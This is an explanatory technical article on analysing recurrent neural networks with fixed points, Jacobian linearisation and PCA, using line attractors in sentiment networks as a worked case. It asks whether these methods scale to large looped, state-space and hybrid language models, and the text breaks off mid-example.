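# Analysing recurrent networks at scale: which methods proven on small networks carry over to very large ones

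## How the internal states of recurrent networks are analysed

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, applying the same calculation at every step. It carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, and this list holds everything the network retains about earlier items. Engineers have used recurrent networks to classify documents, translate between languages and predict text, and neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits.

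Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are right, but even someone who can see every number in the trained network usually doesn't know how it produces those outputs. Researchers have developed a fairly standard routine for working this out, mostly on networks of a hundred to a thousand units with simple tasks. It is a separate question how much of the routine works on far larger networks, whose task may be to continue any text.

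### The update and the hidden state

In symbols, a recurrent network is one equation:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (for example, one word encoded as numbers), $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $F$ is the update, which is the same at every step. The network's width, $n$, is the number of entries in $h_t$. A readout, typically a weighted sum of those entries, turns the final state into an answer.

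Take a network with two units, $a$ and $b$, whose job is to keep a tally of good words minus bad words in a review. The input $x$ is +1 for a good word, −1 for a bad one and 0 for anything else, and the update is

$$a_t = 0.75\,a_{t-1} + 0.25\,b_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad b_t = 0.25\,a_{t-1} + 0.75\,b_{t-1}$$

If the network starts at (0, 0) and reads one good word, its state becomes (1, 0). A neutral word moves the state to (0.75, 0.25), another moves it to (0.625, 0.375), and a long run of them moves it towards (0.5, 0.5). The tally stays at 1 throughout, which neither unit shows on its own. It equals the sum $a + b$, which rises by one with each good word and doesn't change with neutral words. Watching single units is therefore misleading even in this two-unit network. Real networks have many more units and pass these sums through nonlinear functions, so nobody can spot the right combination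 by eye.

### The usual order of work

The analyst first runs the trained network on many test inputs and saves the hidden state at every step. For example, a thousand reviews of 175 words each give 175,000 states, each a list of $n$ numbers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the saved states to a few dimensions so that they can be plotted. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the first two or three directions account for nearly all the variance, a plot along them loses little information. In the two-unit network, the leading direction is the diagonal, along which $a$ and $b$ rise together.

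A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged for a given constant input $x$, so that $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. With $x = 0$, every state of the two-unit network with $a = b$ is a fixed point. These states form a line, called a line attractor, on which the network can store a running total. States that the update changes only very slightly are called slow points, and most analyses treat them like fixed points.

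The analyst linearises $F$ around each fixed point using its Jacobian $J$, the $n$-by-$n$ table of how much each entry of the new state changes when one entry of the old state changes. A small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point then evolves approximately as $\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1}$. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ by the corresponding eigenvalue $\lambda$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add rotation. Displacements shrink where $|\lambda| < 1$, grow where $|\lambda| > 1$ and persist where $|\lambda|$ is close to 1. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is called a saddle. The two-unit network has eigenvalue 1 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, so the tally persists while the difference between the units halves at each step.

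Analysts often convert an eigenvalue into a time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$, the number of steps over which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size or, if $|\lambda| > 1$, grows to about 2.7 times its size. The time constant is 1.4 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999, so a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 can greatly change how long the network's memory lasts.

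*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearising by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point. A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1. An exact line attractor violates this condition along the direction that stores the total. An approximate one may satisfy it, but the theorem may then apply only in a tiny neighbourhood. Linearising around a line attractor therefore has to be justified by measuring the error.

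The last two steps are looser. To compare networks, researchers train several on the same task, with different random starting weights or different designs, and check whether the same fixed points, eigenvalues and geometry appear each time. To state a mechanism, they describe what the network does in terms a person can follow, such as "it adds up evidence along a line". Ideally, they also test the explanation by changing the network's state and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

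### Searching for fixed points

Finding the fixed points is the technical core of all this, and the standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*. Stable fixed points are easy, because a network left to run usually settles into one. Running the dynamics backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither trick finds saddles, which turn out to matter a great deal. Sussillo and Barak's answer was to turn the search into a minimisation problem:

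$$q(h) = |h - F(h, x)|^2$$

This is the squared length of the step the network would take from $h$. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and small at slow points. (Their networks ran in continuous time, so they used the velocity instead of the step, and they included a factor of ½. Neither difference changes the idea.) An ordinary optimiser starts from some state and reduces $q$ until it reaches a local minimum.

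For the two-unit network with no input, $q = 0.125\,(a-b)^2$. Downhill from (1, 0) leads to (0.5, 0.5), and downhill from (3, 1) leads to (2, 2). Each start yields one point on the line, which is why the method needs many starts. Sussillo and Barak drew theirs from states that the network passes through while doing its task. (What the search costs in a wide network, and whether it finds everything, are matters for a later section.)

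A two-variable system of theirs shows the search picking up a saddle:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Trajectories that pass near the middle turn towards one attractor or the other, which may suggest a saddle but doesn't show where it is. Minimising $q$ from points on those trajectories locates the saddle.

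The search can also stop at a point where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak argued for keeping many such points because a trained network does not have to be perfect. If a state takes a thousand seconds to drift noticeably and the task lasts thirty, the drift makes no practical difference. Golub and Sussillo (2018) later released the search as a public toolbox, *FixedPointFinder*.

### The 3-bit flip-flop

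Sussillo and Barak's best-known demonstration uses a small memory task. The network has three inputs and three outputs. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 occasionally arrives on one input, and the matching output must take that value and hold it until the next pulse on the same input, regardless of pulses on the other two. Three outputs with two possible values each make $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so the network needs eight stable states.

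They trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, drove it through every transition between memories, and used 600 of the states it visited as starting points for the search. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones.

A saddle of this kind draws in states from a large region and then sends them towards one of two neighbouring memories. To check that the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak took a single transition and raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back, until at some strength it crossed to the other memory. Nobody had designed this arrangement, which had more saddles than the 12 pairs of memories that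 differ by one bit, and some pairs had more than one saddle between them.

Two other tasks tested the method's limits. A 200-unit network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, one for each value of a constant input. Its states circled at some distance from any fixed point, yet linearising around the fixed point in the middle of each circle gave the right frequency. A 100-unit network had to output the average of the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points in this network, roughly a plane attractor. A set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, reproduced how the network stored a new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) better than how it moved the previous pulse into the older slot (0.074).

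Sussillo and Barak deliberately kept the tasks simple, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional problems.

### Sentiment classification: the model success

Six years later, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the method to explain networks trained on real text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, they trained networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. The four architectures were the plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three gated designs (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate network, or UGRNN), in which learned multipliers control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The three datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the best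 network for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset.

The table gives the test accuracies that Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported, alongside the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one fixed weight per word and ignores word order.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
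| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

The networks were small. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not report their width, but a few hundred units is a reasonable guess. Their eigenvalue plots have an axis running from 0 to 128. A follow-up study a year later analysed a Yelp GRU with the same 95.84% accuracy and referred to its mode number 194, so that network had at least 194 dimensions.

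The main worked example was the LSTM trained on Yelp. In a PCA of its states over 1,000 test reviews, the first two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. Within this low-dimensional space, the state started near the middle and moved towards one end during a positive review and towards the other during a negative one.

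This pattern looked like a line attractor, which the rest of the analysis tested. When the network started from a random state it had visited and received no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps, so approximate fixed points had to be nearby. Minimising $q$ (averaged over units, with a cut-off of $10^{-8}$) gave about 500 of these points per architecture. They lay along a curve whose main direction aligned with the readout.

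The Jacobians' eigenvalues explain why the state stays where it is. Nearly all of them belonged to directions that decay quickly, but the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so by the formula for $\tau$, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of the first word's contribution at the end of the review, and a direction with a time constant of 100 words keeps 17%.

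To see what a single word does, take a word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end. Writing $J^{\text{inp}}$ for the matrix of how the new state responds to the input, the linear account puts the word's effect on the final state at

$$(J)^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_{i} \lambda_i^k \; r_i \, (\ell_i^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

The sum runs over the eigenvalues. The bracket is a single number that measures how strongly the word pushes on mode $i$, and the left eigenvector $\ell_i$ determines which inputs contribute to it. The factor $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of that push that remains at the end, and the right eigenvector $r_i$ is the direction in which the state moves. In the two-unit network, the formula gives a final state of (0.5, 0.5) for a good word, which matches the state the network reached.

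For the slowest mode, $\lambda_1 \approx 1$, so a word counts about the same wherever it appears. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the push for a hundred positive, a hundred negative and a hundred neutral words, positive and negative words pushed in opposite directions and neutral words hardly pushed. The direction of movement $r_1$ ran along the line of fixed points. So the network counts positive words against negative ones, roughly as the two-unit example does. They found the same pattern across architectures and datasets, with some exceptions among the vanilla networks (the one trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation).

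The linear approximation predicted the network's next state reasonably well, with an error of around 10% of the length of the whole state vector, although one word may move the state by less than that. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The line attractor is therefore a good description of what the network does, but the linearised LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, which shows that linear models can do the task and that the poor performance came from repeatedly approximating this particular network.

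A network that only adds up word weights is in effect a bag-of-words classifier, and in the study's accuracy table, an actual bag-of-words classifier beat all four architectures on IMDB. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the study, made a similar point. On Yelp, the GRU beat the bag-of-words classifier by about 2.5 points, a margin that counting words cannot explain. The same reviewer asked what happens in the network when it reads "not bad".

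*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) showed that the network uses word order. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered its accuracy by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, into a region where the next words have a different effect, and the state drifts back over five to ten steps. Two directions captured 96.2% of the variance among these excursions.

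Those directions did not appear in the first two principal components of the states. The researchers found them only by looking for where the response to inputs changes most. When they removed the excursions from the state at every step, accuracy fell about as far as it did with shuffled words, but the basic counting continued. They also used their findings to add weights to a bag-of-words model for modifiers and for the start and end of a review. This raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Few explanations of a trained network have passed such a direct test, and this one required a second study, on a task with two possible answers.

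*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) soon extended the approach of Sussillo and Barak's paper and the 2019 sentiment study to tasks with more than two classes. The approach is still in use. In 2026, *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* used line attractors and their left and right eigenvectors to explain networks that judge causes in diagrams of two to four variables, and *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* applied the same linearisation to networks built to study schizophrenia.

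### Recurrence over time and recurrence over depth

All the networks above are recurrent over time: one update per word, or per tick of a clock. Some recent language models are recurrent in another sense. Most language models are transformers, stacks of different layers that each process the text once. A looped transformer instead sends the text through the same layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write it as

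$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r) \;\text{ for } r = 0, \dots, R-1, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_R)$$

where $P$ prepares the initial state, $F_\theta$ is the reused block of layers and $G$ produces the prediction. The equation looks familiar, but $r$ counts passes over the same text, and no new word arrives between one pass and the next. A 12-layer block applied twice does as many layer applications as an ordinary 24-layer model, with half as many distinct layers. The state is also a different object, since it holds a separate list of numbers for every position in the text and so grows with the text's length.

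Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, warn that people easily conflate two kinds of recurrence, recurrence over time and looping through layers, and that the two differ in what they can compute. To track a situation that changes with every word, a network that is recurrent over time updates its state at each word for as long as the text lasts. In a transformer, whenever the new state depends on the old one in an arbitrary way, it has to sit in a higher layer than the old one. Looping adds more layers, but the model can still run out of them. State-space models such as Mamba pass information from one word to the next within a layer, so they are recurrent over time, although their update is linear in the state for a given input.

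Fixed-point analysis is in one respect better suited to looped models than to networks that read one word per step, because a fixed point is defined only for a constant input. In a network that reads one word per step, the input keeps changing, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues set it to zero, an artificial condition (they also tried the average word, with the same results). In a looped model, the text stays the same from pass to pass. Huginn, a looped language model that repeats a core of four layers, also feeds a representation of the original text back in at every pass, so its update has the form $F(h, x)$ with $x$ held constant. Researchers can therefore study where the state settles under the model's normal operating conditions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that many looped models settle into a cycle that repeats with every pass through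 the block.

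## What counts as large, and why results from small networks may not transfer

Most networks in the classic studies had about 100 to 500 units and did one task. Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, with 1,000 units, was among the largest. "Large" can refer to width, number of layers and parameters, sequence length, variety of inputs and tasks, or the number of networks being compared. A network can be large in one of these ways but not another, and each makes different steps of the analysis harder. A modern language model with recurrent layers is larger than the classic networks in several of them.

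### Five senses of "large"

Much of the mathematics takes more computation as the width, $n$, grows, because the Jacobian has $n^2$ entries. A classic network has a single, unambiguous width. For a language model, developers usually quote the number of values that each layer passes to the next for one token (a word or piece of a word). The memory that the recurrent layers carry from token to token is separate and can be far bigger.

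Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, shows how far apart the two can be. It is a hybrid. According to Kimi's model card, 69 of its 93 layers are recurrent, and the other 24 use attention, which looks back at a stored record of earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a state of fixed size. The layers hand on lists of 7,168 numbers. But each recurrent layer has 96 parallel memories, called heads, in the released configuration that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes, and each head holds a 128-by-128 matrix, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The recurrent state therefore contains

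$$69 \times 96 \times 128 \times 128 \approx 108.5 \text{ million}$$

numbers, over 500,000 times as many as in a 200-unit network.

Large recurrent models have more layers and far more parameters than classic ones. A classic network usually has one recurrent layer, with $n^2$ recurrent weights if it is a vanilla network and $4n^2$ if it is an LSTM, which comes to roughly 10,000 to a million. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters and 27 layers. It also reports that, among Loopie's predecessors, Ouro has up to 2.6 billion parameters and makes four passes, and Huginn has 3.5 billion and makes 32.

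Those pass counts matter for fixed-point analysis. Ouro and Huginn repeat a whole block of layers, whereas Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, so it has 27 separate two-step recurrences. An analyst can still ask where the state would settle if one of Loopie's layers were applied a hundred times, but the model never reaches that point in normal use.

The largest looped model may not be public. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model. According to a statement translated by IT之家 in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Neither account gives Astra's parameter count.

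The table compares typical values from small studies with those of three public models. Mamba-1 is a state-space model without attention. Larger models of this kind exist, but *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) analysed the internal state of Mamba-1.

| Network | Width handed between layers | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small study | 100–500 | 1 | about 10,000 to 1 million |
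| Mamba-1 (state-space) | 2,560 | 64 | 2.8 billion |
| Loopie (looped) | 2,304 | 27, each run twice | 20 billion |
| Kimi K3 (hybrid) | 7,168 | 93, of which 69 recurrent | 2.8 trillion |

Sequence length can grow without any change in the network. The Yelp reviews averaged 175 words, while Kimi K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens. With a time constant of 1,000 words, the sentiment LSTM still kept 84% of the first word's contribution at the end of an average review. Keeping the same share across Kimi K3's full context would require a time constant of about 6 million tokens, or an eigenvalue of about 0.99999983. An error of one part in ten million in that eigenvalue would change the estimated time constant to under 4 million tokens or about 15 million, depending on the direction of the error.

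Large models also handle more varied inputs and outputs. The sentiment networks read one kind of text and gave one of two answers. Kimi K3 works on prose, code, images and video, and any of the roughly 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary may come next. For sentiment, the analyst could compute how strongly a hundred positive and a hundred negative words affected the one mode that mattered. For a model that continues any text, it isn't obvious which words to compare or which mode to measure their effect on.

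Researchers can compare many more small networks than large ones. Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds of them with different starting weights and see which findings recur. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 66 for 12 networks to 499,500 for 1,000. There is only one Kimi K3, and comparisons between large models have to use whatever developers have released. Those models differ in many respects at once. Wang and Reid say that their own checkpoints vary in size, training and competence as well as architecture, so a difference between two of them can't be attributed to any one cause.

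### Why very wide classic networks are rare

Researchers rarely study the effects of width by training a vanilla recurrent network with 100,000 units and analysing it, partly because such networks train badly, though this would be the obvious approach.

Kurtkaya, Harmanli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning rate collapse prevents training recurrent neural networks at scale*, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, studied the learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable. They found that the largest usable learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of neurons:

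$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{n}$$

If a network of 100 units tolerates a learning rate of 0.01, one of 10,000 units tolerates about 0.0001.

A rough calculation makes the result plausible. Each unit adds up signals from all $n$ units. Suppose the signals have size about 1 and a training step moves every incoming weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum. The sum then rises by 0.1 with 100 units, but by 10 with 10,000 units, which is enough to push a typical unit from the middle of its range to the limit. Something similar happens in feedforward networks, but a recurrent network applies the altered weights again at every step of the sequence.

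Shrinking the parameters as the network grows helped only partly, and the larger networks still took longer to learn. Kurtkaya and colleagues add that memory demands are severe, and simple arithmetic supports this. A vanilla network with 100,000 units has $10^{10}$ recurrent weights, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training with a common optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, for a total of 160 gigabytes. Standard training must keep the hidden states of the whole sequence, which adds another 26 gigabytes for 64 sequences of 1,000 steps. By the same calculation, a 1,000-unit network needs under 0.3 gigabytes in total.

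*On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proved that training succeeds, with the error shrinking at a steady geometric rate, if the network's width is at least a certain polynomial in the amount of data and the sequence length. This older result seems more optimistic than the inverse law, but the two are compatible because a guarantee of this kind can hold with very small steps. The inverse law also may not describe the best learning rate at every width. Haas, Bordt and colleagues, writing about neural networks in general, report that optimal learning rates in practice fall more slowly with width than infinite-width theory predicts.

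As a possible remedy, Kurtkaya and colleagues studied low-rank networks, whose $n$-by-$n$ weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 10, a network of 100,000 units needs 2 million recurrent weights instead of 10 billion, so wide networks would take fewer computing resources to train. But these networks are less suitable for testing methods of analysis, because a rank-10 matrix can feed activity back along only ten directions, which makes the dynamics low-dimensional by design. If PCA finds a handful of dominant directions in such a network, they reflect a constraint that the designer imposed, and are little evidence that an unconstrained wide network would have the same simple structure.

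Most very large recurrent models are state-space, hybrid or looped models rather than bigger versions of the classic networks. A 200-unit GRU therefore differs from them in design and task as well as width.

### Three ways for a method to fail

A step of the analysis can require too much memory or computation. The Jacobian of a 1,000-unit network has a million entries and takes up 4 megabytes. Written out in full for Kimi K3's recurrent state, it would have about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up 47 petabytes. Most of those entries are zero or repeat one another within a layer, so nobody would store it in full, and there are often ways to reduce the memory and computation needed. Wang and Reid needed the average effect of Mamba's state on its output, and they computed it from weighted sums without building every Jacobian. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice, because the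 program runs out of memory.

A wrong answer is worse, because the program finishes and the output looks fine. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* measured convergence in randomly initialised 12-layer looped models by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two states and ignores their lengths. In one design, which didn't feed the original text back in at each pass, the similarity became very high although the state never settled. The state kept growing, so each pass changed its direction less and less.

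A state made of two numbers is enough to reproduce the effect. If the state is $(r, 1)$ after pass $r$, it moves by exactly 1 at every pass. Yet the cosine similarity between successive states rises from 0.949 for passes 1 and 2 to 0.999999995 for passes 100 and 101. This can't happen in a vanilla network whose units only take values between −1 and 1, because its state can't keep growing, so someone who had used cosine similarity only on such networks would have had no reason to distrust it.

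Finally, a step may give a correct result that doesn't explain behaviour. The line attractor in the sentiment networks was real, but it didn't account for the GRU's 2.5-point lead over a bag-of-words model. Wang and Reid translated Mamba's recurrent state into the words it made the model more likely to produce, and could often read off the intermediate concept in a two-step question. If the model used that concept to work out its answer, changing the concept should change the answer to match. For a question about a country's language, replacing Brazil with Mexico should produce "Spanish". Instead, the edited models often gave the new concept itself, "Mexico". The concept was in the state, but the edit hadn't reached whatever computation turns a country into a language.

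### The argument, and what can be said against it

Many researchers share the worry about transfer, in one form or another. It can be set out like this:

1. Researchers checked these methods on networks where they knew the answer or could easily verify it.
2. Very large networks differ from those networks in ways the methods depend on.
3. So success on small networks is not by itself evidence that a method works on large ones.

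The methods have turned up things nobody expected, and later checks supported these findings, but the checks were easy. Sussillo and Barak hadn't designed the saddles in their flip-flop network. To check them, it was enough to strengthen one pulse gradually and watch which of two memories the state fell into. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't know in advance how a GRU handles "not", but their explanation could be tested by adding a few weights to a bag-of-words model and seeing whether its accuracy rose. It is hard to think of an equally clean check for an explanation of how a model continues arbitrary text.

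Some of the differences affect whether the routine's assumptions hold. Linearising assumes that a small change in the state has a proportionally small effect. Kimi K3 and Loopie send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts (16 of 896 in Kimi K3), so a tiny change can switch the token to a different expert and make the output jump. The routine also assumes that the hidden state holds everything the network remembers, but a hybrid also keeps an attention record. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model reads a text and then answers a query with either its recurrent state or its attention record reset. The model could not use the recurrent state to look up particular items, so even a complete description of that state might not explain how the model finds a name it read 50 pages earlier.

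The best objection to this concern is that large networks may be more regular than small ones. A small network must perform its task with few units, and the solution it learns may depend on its random starting weights. In wider networks these random effects may average out, and there is some evidence that networks become more alike as they get wider. State-space models are also simpler than GRUs in one respect. Their update is already linear in the state, so linearising it introduces no error.

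Some patterns also appear to hold at very large sizes. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines the few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Across 12 public hybrid models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, these values formed spikes just before the attention layers and plateaus between them. The pattern held for different kinds of recurrent layer and after the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The heights of the spikes were less regular, and within one family of models they didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

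Regularity makes networks easier to analyse, though, only when the method relies on the feature that is regular. Suppose one entry in a list of 7,168 fluctuates with a standard deviation of 100 and all the others with a standard deviation of 1. That entry accounts for 58% of the variance, so PCA ranks it first, whether or not it has anything to do with the computation of interest. If every large model has such entries, PCA will go wrong in the same way on all of them.

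The conclusion is also open to attack, for being too strong. A fixed point has the same definition at any width, and a method that fails on 100 units is unlikely to do better on 100 million. Engineers have reproduced some of the training instabilities of very large transformers in small ones, so small models can clearly be informative about large ones. Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Write $S$ for "the method works on small networks" and $L$ for "it works on large ones":

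$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\neg L \mid S)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\neg L)} \times \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \neg L)}$$

Success on small networks counts as evidence to the extent that the last fraction exceeds 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the methods that work on large networks also work on small ones, and that 60% of those that fail on large networks work on small ones too. Success on small networks then raises the probability that a method works on large networks from 50% to 61%. The fraction gets closer to 1 when small networks are so easy that nearly every method succeeds on them, and it grows when the small test reproduces the feature that might cause trouble at scale. The list's conclusion should therefore be weakened to say that success on small networks is evidence, but usually weak evidence unless someone has shown that the conditions that produced it still hold in the large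 network.

### Four tests of transfer

Researchers can look for stronger evidence in four ways.

One test is to try the method on a large network with a known answer. For example, an engineer could hide the two-unit tally from the previous section among 10,000 units, by mixing its two directions into all of them and giving the remaining directions unrelated activity. A method passes if it recovers the tally's direction and its eigenvalue of 1 about as accurately as it does in a small network, and if it finds no tally in a network without one. Wang and Reid, who used questions with known intermediate concepts, checked for false findings by repeating their readings with the entries of the state shuffled. On poetry, the real reading of Mamba-2's state scored 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.052 more than the shuffled control. A limitation of planted answers is that a mechanism an engineer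 can build may be tidier than one a network learns.

Another test is to widen the network and keep the task the same, say from 100 units to 1,000 and then 10,000. The method passes if its conclusions about the number of stable states, the slowest time constants and the arrangement of the states settle as the width grows, until changing the width affects them no more than changing the random starting weights does. The computation it needs also has to stay manageable. The learning rate needs adjusting at each width, for the reasons above. Otherwise the wide networks may look different only because they trained badly.

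The task can also become harder while the network's design stays the same. A method transfers to the harder task only if its explanation still accounts for the network's behaviour. Finding the old structure again isn't enough, since a line attractor may survive in a network that now computes mostly in some other way. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo set a useful standard when their additions to a bag-of-words model closed about 90% of its gap to the GRU. If the same kind of explanation closed only 30% of the gap on a task with 20 possible answers, the method would have failed to transfer, even if it still produced clear plots.

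The last test is a direct trial on a large model. Nobody knows the correct explanation of such a model, so a plausible account of its states is weak evidence. To pass, the analyst has to predict how particular changes to the state will alter the model's output on texts that were not used to form the explanation, and the predictions have to come true more often than they do for random changes of the same size. Wang and Reid included that control, with three random directions for each of their main edits. A direct trial is the only one of these tests that uses the model people want to understand, but the reason for a failure may be unclear. The method may have given a wrong answer, or a right one about a part of the state that the model hardly uses. Telling these apart usually requires returning to a network whose correct explanation is known.

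## Finding fixed points and linearising in high dimensions

Finding fixed points and linearising around them both depend directly on a network's width. The amount of computation is the obvious worry, but it is the easiest problem to deal with. It is harder to know whether the search has found the points that matter, and whether points computed for a constant input are informative about a network that reads a new word at every step.

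### The cost of the Jacobian

The Jacobian of a network with $n$ units has $n^2$ entries, so storing it at four bytes per entry takes $4n^2$ bytes. Finding all its eigenvalues and eigenvectors takes a number of operations roughly proportional to $n^3$.

| Units | Entries in the Jacobian | Memory | Operations, relative to 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 64 kilobytes | 1 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 64 megabytes | 32,768 |
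| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | about 480 billion |

The Jacobian has to be decomposed separately at each fixed point, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of units. If a computer takes a hundredth of a second for a 128-unit network, it would need about five and a half minutes for 4,096 units and 150 years for a million. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had about 500 approximate fixed points per architecture in their sentiment study, so decomposing the Jacobian at all of them would take almost two days even with 4,096 units.

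Most of this cost is avoidable, because an analyst rarely needs the whole matrix. It is usually enough to have the product $Jv$, the change in the next state that follows from a small change $v$ in the current one. Running the update twice gives it approximately:

$$Jv \approx \frac{F(h + \varepsilon v, x) - F(h, x)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Automatic differentiation, which training already relies on, gives the same product without the approximation, and a similar calculation gives $J^{\top}v$. Neither of them builds $J$. The basic search for fixed points never needed the full matrix in the first place, since the gradient it follows is

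$$\nabla q = 2\,(I - J)^{\top}\,(h - F(h, x))$$

and $J$ appears there only in a product with a single vector.

Products with $J$ are also enough to find its largest eigenvalues. The simplest method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $J$, rescaling as it goes. In the two-unit tally network, the vector turns towards the diagonal, as the state does during a run of neutral words. The method is slow when the leading eigenvalues are close together. With time constants of 1,000 and 100 words, as for the slowest modes in the sentiment LSTM, it takes about 510 multiplications to reduce the second mode to 1% of its original share. Better algorithms combine the intermediate vectors instead of discarding them, and usually need far fewer multiplications.

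How much this saves depends on the network. In a vanilla network, the recurrent weights are themselves an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, so running one with a million units already requires 4 terabytes for the weights. The method then mainly saves operations, since 510 products take about $5 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications and a full decomposition takes something like $10^{18}$. It saves a lot of memory only when the weights take up much less room than the Jacobian. For example, a low-rank network with a million units and rank 10 has 20 million recurrent weights, which take up 80 megabytes.

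Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, applied the same idea to a much bigger object. They studied how a training step changes a network's activity across all trials and time steps. One of their two operators, the propagator, takes a small push to the state at every moment of every trial and returns the resulting change in all the trajectories. For 1,000 units, 100 trials and 100 time steps, there are $10^7$ numbers going in and $10^7$ coming out, so the operator written as a matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries and take up 400 terabytes. Their code carries the perturbation forward one step at a time instead:

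$$p_{t+1} = J_t\,p_t + u_{t+1}$$

Here $u_t$ is the push at step $t$, $p_t$ is the change it has produced so far, and $J_t$ is the Jacobian at the network's state at that step. The perturbation takes 40 megabytes. Hazelden and colleagues' second operator describes how a push acts through the weights, and the code computes it from standard Jacobian-vector products.

These methods return only a few leading eigenvalues. That may be enough to analyse a line attractor, but in the sentiment networks, "not" and "extremely" also cause excursions that fade within five to ten words. A mode that fades this quickly has an eigenvalue of about 0.9 at most, so a list of the three slowest modes could easily omit it.

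Eigenvalues can also mislead even when the analyst has all of them. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

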